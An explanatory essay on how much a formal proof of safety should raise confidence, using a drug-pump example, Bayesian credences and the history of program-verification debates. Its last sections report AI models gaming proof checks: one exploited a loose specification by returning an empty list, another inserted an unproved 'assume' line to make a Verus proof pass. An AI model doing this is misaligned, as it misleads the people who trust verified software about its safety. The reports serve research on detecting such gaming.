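# When a proof with doubtful premises raises confidence in safety

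## What a proof of safety claims and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers require. The designers write down the required behaviour in a precise mathematical language, describe the system in the same language, and prove that any system that fits the description behaves as required. The usual alternative is testing, in which people run the program on a selection of inputs and check the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that tests serve to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

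A proof of safety covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. But it applies to a description of the system, which may not match the built system that patients and airline passengers depend on. How much confidence the proof should add depends on how well the description fits the built system and on how safe people had reason to think the system was before the proof.

Four things go into a verified system. The program is the text of the instructions that the machine carries out. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. The model of the environment describes mathematically whatever outside the program affects it, such as the processor, the sensors and sometimes an attacker. The proof derives the specification from the program and the model in small logical steps. Such proofs can run to many thousands of lines, so people use a proof checker, a small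 program that accepts or rejects each step. As Bernstein (2025) explains in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, most checkers are part of a larger package called a proof assistant, which also includes software for constructing proofs and a library of proofs already checked.

### A drug pump with a proof

Imagine a pump that feeds a strong painkiller into a hospital patient's vein. The maximum dose is 10 milligrams in any 60 minutes. A sensor measures the flow, and a small program, the controller, adds up the readings of the past hour and shuts the valve before the total passes 9.8 milligrams. The margin is there because the sensor is accurate only to 2%. A measured 9.8 milligrams can stand for a true dose of up to 10 (9.8 divided by 0.98), but no more. The engineers prove this theorem:

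> If the flow sensor always reads within 2% of the true flow, the clock keeps correct time and the processor carries out every instruction as modelled, then the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in any 60 minutes.

The proof holds for every possible sequence of readings and button presses. To conclude that the pump is safe, the engineers must also assume that safety requires nothing more than keeping to 10 milligrams an hour. With that assumption, they have a conditional guarantee, a proved statement of the form "if the premises hold, the system is safe". The premises are whatever must be true of the world for the guarantee to apply. Here they are the assumptions about the sensor, clock and processor, and the assumption that the specification is adequate.

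The "trusted base", or "trusted computing base", is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. The pump's trusted base includes the sensor, the clock, the processor, the specification and the proof checker. If the proof covered only the source code that programmers write, the trusted base would also include the compiler, which translates that code into instructions for the processor.

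### How a verified pump can still give an overdose

Suppose the sensor drifts with age until it reads 10% low. The controller still shuts the valve at a measured 9.8 milligrams, but by then the patient has received almost 10.9. Or suppose a nurse puts the pump's clock forward an hour for summer time. The controller discards the past hour's readings as out of date, and a patient who has just had a full dose can have another immediately. In both cases an assumption about the environment is false. The theorem remains true, because it covers only pumps whose sensors and clocks satisfy its assumptions.

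Even if every assumption holds and the pump behaves as its engineers proved it would, it can still do harm, because the specification omits things that matter. The specification sets an upper limit on the dose but no lower one, so a pump that never opened its valve would satisfy it. So would a pump that stopped in the middle of an operation without sounding an alarm. The specification also leaves out the patient's weight, and 10 milligrams an hour might be safe for an adult but kill a small child.

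In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989), the inventor of the programming language Lisp, illustrated this gap with a program that directs landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's outputs to its inputs by requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. But the goal is for the aircraft to land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy thought safe landings could be proved too, given a mathematical theory of how pilots and aeroplanes behave. The logician Jon Barwise was less hopeful about theories of that kind. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, he wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake"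 compared with modelling a program's user, because the model would have to include her beliefs about the program, her desires and her skill with a mouse.

The remaining possibility is that the checker accepted a bad proof. Suppose pausing and restarting the pump wrongly resets the controller's running total to zero. A patient can then receive two full doses within minutes, so the theorem is false and no valid proof of it exists. But the checker also has a bug, perhaps in how it handles remainders, and accepts a step that does not follow. The pump gives an overdose even though the sensor, clock and processor all work and the specification is what the hospital wanted.

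An obvious remedy is to verify the checker, but whatever verifies it could also be wrong. McCarthy argued that a checker is worth a great deal of human scrutiny because it is a single program that many people use. He added that it can check a proof of its own correctness. This settles nothing in principle, but a bug is unlikely to take the exact form that would make the checker pass itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related 2007 argument by Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord that a proof checker is easier to verify than most software because it is relatively small.

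No checker can catch a wrong specification. According to the reference manual of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an accepted proof is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning. Each of these faults takes a different person to find. A technician with a measuring cylinder can catch the drifting sensor, but it takes a doctor or a nurse to notice that the specification leaves out children, and perhaps a logician to find the flaw in the checker.

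### The dispute over proving programs correct

Some critics doubted that this could work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. This exposes errors, though sometimes late. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull, so people won't read them and therefore won't come to believe them. They also predicted that an automatic verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'" for a real program, because any real program is complex enough to contain mistakes.

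That prediction failed. Engineers have since verified working systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4, and Bernstein points to a computer-checked proof that very fast encryption software, written in machine language, computes the right function. Writing such proofs also takes less work than it used to. Bernstein, a newcomer to proof assistants, wrote computer-checked proofs for four research papers in a few weeks per paper. The argument about readers is now much weaker, because a computer can check proofs that people find dull.

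Even after a theorem is proved, somebody still has to understand what it means. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

Two other points in the 1979 paper have lasted better. The first is that a requirement begins as an informal wish and a program is a formal object, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no proof can cover. The second is that a programmer whose program has passed the verifier still does not know, as De Millo and colleagues wrote, "to what extent it is reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe". They feared that belief in a proof would lead designers to remove safeguards, and they cited Euclid, a programming language meant for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling errores while a program runs, because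 they expected every Euclid program to be verified. The equivalent for the pump would be to remove a mechanical flow limiter because the controller has a proof.

Leslie Lamport published a rebuttal, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), and later said that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with a wildly unrealistic idea of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification held, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

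The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and subject to proof, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. Because people learn how a physical machine behaves by observation, which never yields the certainty of a proof, he concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

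The target was a remark by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming "an exact science" because all the consequences of running a program can be deduced from its text. Barwise's 1989 report on the quarrel for American mathematicians quoted a shortened form of the remark. Richard Dudley of MIT wrote in to point out that it omitted the words "in any given environment", which state the condition under which the theorem holds. Barwise replied that the words don't remove the ambiguity, since "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings of a real computer or a mathematical model of them, and it is possible to prove things only about the model.

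Most of the replies to Fetzer accepted the gap between model and machine but denied that it was fatal to verification. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young compared a physical logic gate with the mathematical function that describes it. They granted that gates do not always behave like their functions, but argued that denying any useful relation between the two means denying that physical science is possible. Barwise similarly argued that program verification is applied mathematics, with the uncertainty that applied mathematics always has. An astronomer who proves theorems about a model of the solar system learns something about planets if the model is good. Engineers built the computer, so their models of it ought to be better than most.

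Barwise held that conclusions stay close to the facts provided that the axioms are close to the facts and the world is "continuous enough", but computers often don't behave continuously. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares them to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. If the pump's sensor is accurate to 3% where the theorem assumes 2%, the patient receives at most 10.1 milligrams, so the proof's conclusion is still nearly correct. But if the clock jumps once, the dose can double.

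Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people did believe this. In the same draft that listed the ways a verified program can fail, McCarthy wrote that the goal of verification was to eliminate the need to test programs on cases. In practice, verified systems are still tested. The seL4 developers test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the system's timing, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

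### "Up to modelling assumptions"

The settlement of that dispute now appears as a caveat. A 2016 report from a US National Science Foundation workshop said that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". In *BP*, a paper on what proofs about secure software are worth, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain that "all possible attacks" covers only the attacks that the model includes, and that "secure" applies to the real system only while it behaves as the model does. They compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Few people read the assumptions. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained that the proofs do not show this.

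Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by what people can do about them. Some concern how people set up and run the system, and its operators can make these true. For example, a hospital can recalibrate its sensors every month and lock the pump's clock. Others are hypotheses about the world, such as that the processor performs as its manual describes, and the operators can only investigate these. The rest concern attackers, who might, for instance, reach the pump through a wireless connection. Engineers may be tempted to assume a weaker attacker, because they can always make a proof easier that way.

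The assumptions behind a proof can be hard to find. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a mathematical model of ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. The manufacturer's manual describes the results of certain instructions as "unknown", which means they may vary from one moment to the next. The model represents them all by a single value, unspecified but fixed, and somebody would have to read some 7,000 lines of definitions carefully to discover this. Murray and van Oorschot judge the mismatch harmless for the theorem that other researchers had proved with the model, which was about preventing two programs from leaking information to each other. But the same model could almost certainly be used to prove that a given instruction always produces the same unknown value, which nobody should believe of a real chip. A model that is good enough for proving one property may therefore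 be useless for proving another.

### Credence, before and after

When a proof gives less than certainty, we can describe how much it gives using credences, the probabilities that people give to claims. A hospital engineer who has worked with similar pumps and read the maker's test reports might be 90% confident that a new model will never give an overdose. This is her prior credence, the one she holds before she hears of the proof. When she learns something relevant, she updates her credence, raising it if what she learned was more likely with a safe pump than with an unsafe one, and lowering it if it was less likely. A successful trial on 500 patients would raise it, but not by much if most unsafe pumps would also have passed.

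Rushby (2007), in *What Use is Verified Software?*, treats formal verification as one item of evidence among several. A theorem may state unconditionally that a program will never produce a certain kind of error, but an evaluator can still be only 99.9% confident in the evidence for it. Rushby expects verification will seldom stand alone, because the proof may leave out important properties or cover only part of the system, and the verification itself may contain a mistake.

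A valid proof lets the engineer rule out the cases in which the sensor, clock and processor all work correctly but the pump still exceeds its limit. It doesn't make the drifting sensor, the change to summer time or the small child any less likely. The proof should therefore reassure her a good deal if most of her 10% doubt was about the software, but very little if she was mainly worried about the sensor.

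Murray and van Oorschot are wary of quantifying any of this without a large body of data to check the numbers against. They also ask how much of a proof's value remains when one of its many assumptions is false. They doubt that all of it disappears, since it would be naive to expect every assumption in a large project to hold, but they knew of no way to measure what remains.

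## How a proof changes the probability that a system is safe

A hospital engineer who hears of a proof that a pump is safe can calculate how the news should change her confidence in the pump's safety. "Safe" here means that the pump will never give a patient an overdose. She starts by assigning a prior probability to each of four possibilities, so that the four probabilities add up to 1.

| | Pump is safe | Pump is unsafe |
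|---|---|---|
| All the premises hold | a | b (covered risk) |
| At least one premise fails | c | d (uncovered risk) |

Her prior credence is a + c that the pump is safe and a + b that the premises are true. The covered risk, b, is the chance that the pump gives an overdose even though all the premises hold, including those about the sensor and the clock, for instance because of a mistake in the program. The uncovered risk, d, is the chance that a premise fails and the pump is unsafe, for instance because the sensor drifts and reads low. A premise can also fail harmlessly, which is why c is not zero. For example, a sensor that reads high makes the controller shut the valve too early, which doesn't cause an overdose.

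A valid proof rules out b. Checkers have sometimes accepted invalid proofs, but suppose that this one is valid. The usual way to update on such news, which philosophers call conditionalization, is to set the excluded possibility to zero and scale up the others in proportion until they again add up to 1. Since a, c and d add up to 1 − b, the engineer divides each of them by 1 − b:

- Her credence in safety rises from a + c to (a + c)/(1 − b).
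- The risk falls from b + d to d/(1 − b).
- Her credence in the premises falls from a + b to a/(1 − b).

### Two pumps, two proofs

Suppose the hospital is considering two pumps. One comes from a new company that buys good sensors but has never written medical software. The other comes from an established company whose software has run for years without trouble, and the engineer mainly worries about how the wards will maintain the sensors and clocks. Both companies now announce a proof.

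| | Newcomer, before | Newcomer, after | Veteran, before | Veteran, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises hold, safe (a) | 50% | 77% | 80% | 80.4% |
| Premises hold, unsafe (b) | 35% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| A premise fails, safe (c) | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15.1% |
| A premise fails, unsafe (d) | 5% | 8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| **Credence in safety** | 60% | 92% | 95% | 95.5% |
| **Credence in the premises** | 85% | 77% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

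The newcomer's proof cuts the risk from 40% to just under 8%, while the veteran's cuts it from 5% to 4.5%, a change that would hardly affect anyone's decision to buy. The veteran may have worked just as hard on its proof, but that proof removed a risk the engineer already thought very small.

The difference comes mainly from how much of the risk is covered, although the premises are also slightly less credible for the veteran's pump. Suppose two other pumps each have a prior credence of 90% in safety and 85% in the premises. If nine of the ten percentage points of risk are covered, a proof raises the credence in safety to 98.9%. If only one is covered, the proof raises it to 90.9%. So the engineer needs to know where the risk lay as well as how far to trust the premises. Her trust in the premises limits the uncovered risk, which can't be larger than the chance that some premise fails. If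 she were certain of the premises, d would be zero and the proof would make her certain that the pump was safe.

Her credence in the premises falls even though a proof about software gives her no direct evidence about sensors. Suppose her doubts about the newcomer's pump began with unexplained overdoses in trials of similar models. If she now learns that the software can't cause an overdose while the sensor and clock are working, she has more reason to suspect the sensor and clock.

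We can use the same numbers to give a rough answer to the question Murray and van Oorschot raised about how much of a proof's value remains when an assumption is false. If the engineer finds that a premise of the newcomer's proof has failed, only c and d are left, and her credence in safety drops to 10/15, or 67%, which is what it would have been without any proof. A finer analysis can recover part of the proof's value when a premise is only slightly wrong, as with the sensor that is accurate to 3% instead of 2%. The engineers can then prove a slightly higher limit on the dose, which may still be safe.

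### The floor under a valid argument

Logicians usually ask how improbable a conclusion could be when its premises are uncertain. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all the premises are, so it must be at least as probable as the premises all being true. People seldom know that joint probability, but they may have a view about how probable each premise is. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, because the conclusion can be false only if some premise is, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The logician Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain deduction on this result, which Patrick Suppes established in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

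If a proof has ten premises and the engineer is 99% sure of each, her doubts add up to 10%, so the probability that the pump is safe is at least 90%. It is exactly 90% only if no two premises ever fail together and every failure makes the pump unsafe. The chance that all ten premises hold is about 90.4% (0.99 to the tenth power) if they fail independently, and 99% if they always fail together.

In 1975, Adams and Levine showed in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this floor is the best possible in general when the argument needs all its premises. With a hundred such premises at 99% each, the floor is zero. For example, suppose a lottery has a hundred tickets and one certain winner, and the premises are that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Each premise is 99% probable, but together they imply that no ticket wins,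 which has probability zero. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies the general pattern, in which extra premises leave a wider range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

Doubt about a premise adds less uncertainty to the conclusion if the argument could do without that premise. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 report that they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every report, but the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still be true if 29 of those 629 reports were false. Engineers might similarly fit the pump with two sensors and prove that it is safe if at least one of them works. If they give each sensor a 4% chance of not working, the pair adds at most 4 percentage points to the uncertainty of the conclusion, while a proof that needed both sensors to work could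 add as much as 8.

The floor limits which credences a person can consistently hold at one time. It doesn't measure how far a proof should move them, and it is often lower than her credence in safety before the proof. In the pump example, she starts with 90% credence in safety, and the proof covers nine of the ten percentage points of risk. After the proof, her credence in the premises is 83.5%, so the floor under safety is also 83.5%, which is no use to someone who was already at 90%. Yet the proof has cut the risk from 10% to 1.1%. The floor is so low because it counts only the cases in which the premises hold, and she gives another 15.4% to the pump being safe even though a premise fails.

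An argument can also have a high floor without raising confidence in its conclusion. "The pump is safe, so the pump is safe" is valid, and its floor equals the engineer's credence in safety. But the premise and the conclusion are the same claim, so the premise can't hold while the pump is unsafe, and the covered risk was zero from the start. Tod (2026), in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*, cites an argument of this form among those that lead critics to reject validity as a measure of strength.

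### What validity is worth when the premises are uncertain

In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) propose that "argumentation is learning", meaning that a person who accepts an argument's premises, firmly or tentatively, has learned something. They measure the argument's strength by how much this raises her credence in the conclusion. Even a sound argument is weak by this measure if she already believed the conclusion, because her credence has little room to rise. A proof that software is safe can therefore be weaker for an engineer who is already confident after a year of testing it than for one who hasn't tested it.

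A valid argument with doubtful premises doesn't make its conclusion certain, and an invalid argument can also raise a credence. Eva and Hartmann argue that validity still matters because evidence for the premises of a valid argument always counts as evidence for its conclusion, whatever the person believed beforehand. They prove this for two standard forms of valid argument, including the one used in a proof of safety: if the premises hold, the pump is safe; the premises hold; so the pump is safe. Once someone is certain of the first statement, any rise in their credence in the second must raise their credence that the pump is safe.

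The newcomer's pump shows how much a proof can change what an engineer learns from checking its premises. If she learns that all the premises hold before she hears of the proof, her credence in safety falls slightly, from 60% to 59% (50 divided by 85), because she had thought an overdose a little more likely with working sensors and untried software than with a failed premise. After she hears of the proof, the same discovery would raise her credence from 92% to 100%. So if the hospital checks the sensors every month, she may learn little about overdoses from the results until somebody has proved the theorem.

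Eva and Hartmann found one class of invalid arguments with the same property, those in which the conclusion implies the premises. Testing is an example, because a pump that never gives an overdose will have given none in 500 trials. The inference from the trials to every future use is invalid, but a successful trial cannot lower the credence in safety. They proved that when the premises are plain statements of fact, only valid arguments and arguments of this kind have the property. They conjectured something similar for arguments that include premises of the form "if A, then B".

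A proof of safety gives the engineer a conditional statement, that the system is safe if the premises are true, and premises of this form need special care. Eva and Hartmann's rule is that she should fit in what she has learned while changing her credences as little as possible, by a mathematical measure of the distance between the old ones and the new. If she lets her credence in the proof's premises move freely, it will typically fall as her credence in safety rises. When she becomes certain of the conditional statement, the rule gives the same answer as dividing by 1 − b.

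But she may think the proof is no evidence about the premises, in which case she can hold her credence in them fixed. For the newcomer's pump, the premises then stay at 85%, the 35% she had given to b all moves to a, and her credence in safety rises to 95% instead of 92%. Which figure is better depends on where her doubts came from. If they began with unexplained overdoses, ruling out the software should make her more suspicious of the sensor. If she doubted the software because the maker was inexperienced, and had separately read the sensor's data sheet, a proof about the software is no reason to think worse of the sensor. The remaining risk is 8% or 5%, and in both cases it comes entirely from d.

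All this assumes that she fully accepts the conditional statement. Eva and Hartmann show that if she becomes only somewhat more confident in it, learning for certain that the premises hold can lower her confidence in the conclusion. This can happen if she had thought the pump much more likely to be safe when a premise fails than when they all hold, perhaps because any fault in the sensor closes the valve.

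### When the calculated risk is tiny

People often quote very small probabilities for disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates such a number is really giving the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

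P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. She also thinks that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which brings the total chance of catastrophe to just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

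Ord and colleagues had particle colliders in mind. Some people had feared that the collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the collider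 had apparently been safe despite the flaw in the argument.

In the debate about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody has enough experience with arguments about black holes to say that such arguments are wrong that rarely.

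Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But when the calculated risk is almost zero, practically any other figure will be higher. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. They also argue that safety arguments can be reassuring enough even though any of them might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them are flawed, and the remaining risk can become small enough to accept. Applying the reasoning to their own paper, they find that even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million.

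A proof of safety is the extreme case, because the calculated risk is zero. Ord and colleagues note that a report which calls a disaster impossible shows only that the disaster is impossible if the argument is sound. If a failed premise counts as a flaw, their equation gives the same result as the four possibilities. After the newcomer's proof, the engineer thinks there is a 23% chance that some premise fails and, in that case, a one in three chance of an overdose. The product is just under 8%, which is the uncovered risk after scaling. A proof can support a claim of one failure in a billion only if there are grounds for thinking that the uncovered risk is also that small.

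Ord and colleagues also divide errors in an argument into those in the background theory, the model of the particular situation, and the calculation. Formal verification deals with the calculation, where mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. Pooling studies of hospitals, they estimate that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and they think one mistake in a thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for people who assess risks. A proof checker should do far better than that. But it would not have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, who predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

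### Why a proof can be news

Another objection to the whole calculation is that the rules of probability require a person to give every logical truth a credence of 1. Whether the newcomer's program keeps within its limit, given the premises, is a matter of logic, because it depends only on the text of the program and the definitions in the theorem. An ideally rational engineer with the program in front of her would therefore already have known the answer. She would never have given 35% to b, and she would learn nothing from the proof.

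*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how strange this requirement is, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a conclusion can't be less probable than a claim that implies it. A perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never worked it out. Philosophers call knowing every such truth logical omniscience.

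The objection doesn't apply to some of the engineer's uncertainty. If the maker keeps its code secret, she doesn't know which program the pump runs, and even a perfect logician could not deduce that without seeing the code. For her, the announcement of a proof is ordinary evidence about a program she hasn't seen. The objection is harder to answer for the newcomer's own programmers, who have all the code and still don't know whether it contains a mistake. Most people would say that this ignorance isn't irrational.

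The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues describe proposals of this kind as requiring a person's credences to respect a logical implication only once she has proved it. A programmer can then give some credence to b until a proof rules it out, when she must set that credence to zero. But this doesn't settle which other possibilities should receive the credence she takes from b.

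The philosopher Daniel Garber took up that gap, among other problems, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He considers a person who learns an implication and then adjusts her other credences only until they are consistent. This leaves her too much freedom. In the newcomer's case, she could move the whole 35% from b to a and conclude that the pump is probably safe. She could also move it all to d and conclude that a premise is as likely as not to have failed and that the pump is as dangerous as she had thought. Both sets of credences are consistent with the theorem.

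Garber's interest in the subject came from the history of science. When Einstein published his theory of gravity in 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, yet this observation increased Einstein's confidence in his own theory. Garber argued that Einstein's confidence rose because he learned a logical fact, that his theory implied the shift. If so, a theory of scientific evidence has to allow for learning logical facts, because treating them as known from the start leaves out what raised Einstein's confidence.

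Garber's solution is to apply probability only to the few sentences that matter for the problem. He treats "the theory implies the observation" as one of these sentences, with no inner structure, so the rules of probability no longer force its credence to be 0 or 1. He requires that anyone certain of both A and "A implies B" also be certain of B, and proves that people can meet this condition while remaining unsure about the implication. They can then update on learning the implication as they would on learning anything else.

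In his worked example, a scientist is certain of an observation and has 40% credence in a theory. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the theory is true and implies the observation, and a 10% chance that it is false but still implies it, so she gives 40% in total to the theory implying the observation. When she discovers that it does, she rules out the cases where it doesn't, and her credence in the theory rises to 30/40, or 75%.

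Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence, and that standard Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. The programmers with the pump need less from Garber than historians of science do, because they only need to be able to hold a credence between 0 and 1 in the theorem without breaking the rules of probability.

Garber's method also exposes an assumption in the formulas for a, c and d. Dividing all three by 1 − b keeps them in the same proportions, which is right only if the engineer would have been equally likely to learn that the theorem holds in each of the three remaining cases. For example, if the designers chose their premises to make the proof succeed, she was more likely to hear of a proof when the premises were false.

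None of this settles what credence the programmers should give the theorem before they have a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer, modelled on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that will be worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's credences are the prices at which she will buy and sell these shares, so a credence of 50% means a price of 50 cents. Roughly, no trader who uses a reasonably fast method of calculation and can afford only limited losses should be able to make unlimited profits from her over time. In the classic argument for the rules of probability, nobody at all should be able to devise bets that are sure to beat her. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement to cover only traders with limited powers of calculation.

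Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the requirement, and prove that its credences have many of the properties one would want. It learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if it has no quick way of finding the digit. It also learns to recognise patterns well before it could prove them, for example that a program's outputs always stay within a certain range. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical", because it is extremely slow and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run. No programmer can use it to find out whether 35% is the right figure for b. But it shows that credences about unproved theorems can be better or worse, and that a good reasoner will often expect a theorem before she sees the proof. The veteran's programmers, after years of watching their software stay within its limits, could reasonably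 have given b only half a percent.

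## When a proof adds nothing or lowers confidence

The hospital engineer learns both the theorem and the fact that a company produced and published this proof. The formulas for updating on a proof account only for the theorem. How safe the product is can affect whether a company pays for a proof, which premises it allows itself and whether it announces the result.

The mathematician Julia Robinson drew a conclusion from a similar decision when she was nine and ill with scarlet fever. In a memoir quoted in *One person’s modus ponens…* (2014), she recalled wanting a bicycle more than anything. Her father assured her that she would get one when she was well, and she took this to mean that she was not going to get well. She did recover, but her reasoning would have been sound if fathers mostly made such promises to children who were not going to recover.

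### What publication reveals

News of a proof should raise the engineer's confidence in safety only if she was more likely to hear it about a safe pump than about an unsafe one. Suppose a third maker's pump has been on the wards for a year. If the pump is safe, the maker pays for a proof only three times in ten, because the work is expensive and the pump sells without it. If the program can cause an overdose even when the premises hold, no valid proof exists. But if the sensor drifts and nurses begin to report overdoses, the maker has a strong reason to reassure its customers, and nine times in ten it publishes a proof. It can do so honestly, because the proof is about the software and lists an accurate sensor among its premises.

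| | Before | Chance of a published proof | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises hold, safe (a) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 38.5% |
| Premises hold, unsafe (b) | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A premise fails, safe (c) | 20% | 30% | 6% | 15.4% |
| A premise fails, unsafe (d) | 20% | 90% | 18% | 46.2% |

The engineer multiplies each credence by the chance of a published proof in that case, then divides by the total, 39%. Her credence in safety falls from 70% to 54%, although the theorem is true and nobody has lied to her. If she had only set b to zero and scaled up the rest, it would have risen to 78%. The results differ because unsafe pumps of this kind come with a proof 60% of the time and safe ones only 30% of the time. If the maker had published no proof, her credence in safety would have risen to 80%.

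The more of the risk a proof covers, the more suspicion it takes for the proof to lower confidence. If safe pumps are equally likely to come with a proof whether or not the premises hold, a proof lowers confidence only when it is more than (b + d)/d times as likely in case d as for a safe pump. This threshold is 1.5 for this maker. It is 8 for the newcomer, whose proof covered most of the risk, but only 1.1 for the veteran, so even a slight suspicion about why the veteran published would mean that its proof lowers confidence.

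Publication can also raise confidence in safety more than the theorem alone would. If careful companies are more likely to pay for proofs, the chance of publication might be 60% for a safe pump and 20% in case d, and the third maker's proof would raise confidence in safety to 91%. If a regulator required every company to attempt a proof and publish it, and the attempts succeeded equally often in cases a, c and d, confidence would be 78% again. The engineer will seldom have data on these chances, but she can often find out whether a company was required to produce its proof or chose to.

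Anyone who searches for a program that a proof checker will accept may find one that passes for the wrong reason, so selection can happen even without a seller who has something to hide. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a test of how well AI models write programs together with proofs, describes a specification meant to require that a program sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. As written, it allows the program to return an empty list for any input, and a model exploited this by submitting such a program. An adequate specification is one of the premises, so a gap like this is part of the uncovered risk, and in this case it also made a proof easier to get.

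### Premises chosen to fit the proof

When engineers get stuck on a proof, they can change the program or add an assumption. Suppose the newcomer's engineers can't prove that the pump stays within the dose limit when someone pauses and restarts it. They add the assumption that nobody pauses the pump during treatment, which lets them complete the proof. Every case in which a pause leads to an overdose now counts as a failed premise, so its probability moves from covered to uncovered risk. If these cases made up 30 of the 35 percentage points of covered risk, b drops to 5% and d rises to 35%. The proof then raises credence in safety from 60% to 63%, whereas the original theorem would have raised it to 92%.

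Even 63% may be too high if the engineer knows why the assumption is there. The proof may have got stuck because the pump really does give an overdose after a pause, or because the proof was hard. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had AI models prove properties of software designs, many of them for systems that run on several computers at once. In one run, the model writing the proof declared the property false. A second model, instructed to resist such claims, rejected the argument, and the first model then proved the property.

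If the engineers keep adding assumptions, they may end up with one that implies safety by itself, such as "the controller always closes the valve in time". The proof then removes no more risk than the argument "the pump is safe, so the pump is safe". AI models sometimes assume the conclusion in this way. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, accepts any statement marked "assume" without proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model's proof about a function that reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model had inserted a line assuming that every number was below the threshold. The researchers now check for added assumptions by comparing each program before and after the model has worked on it.

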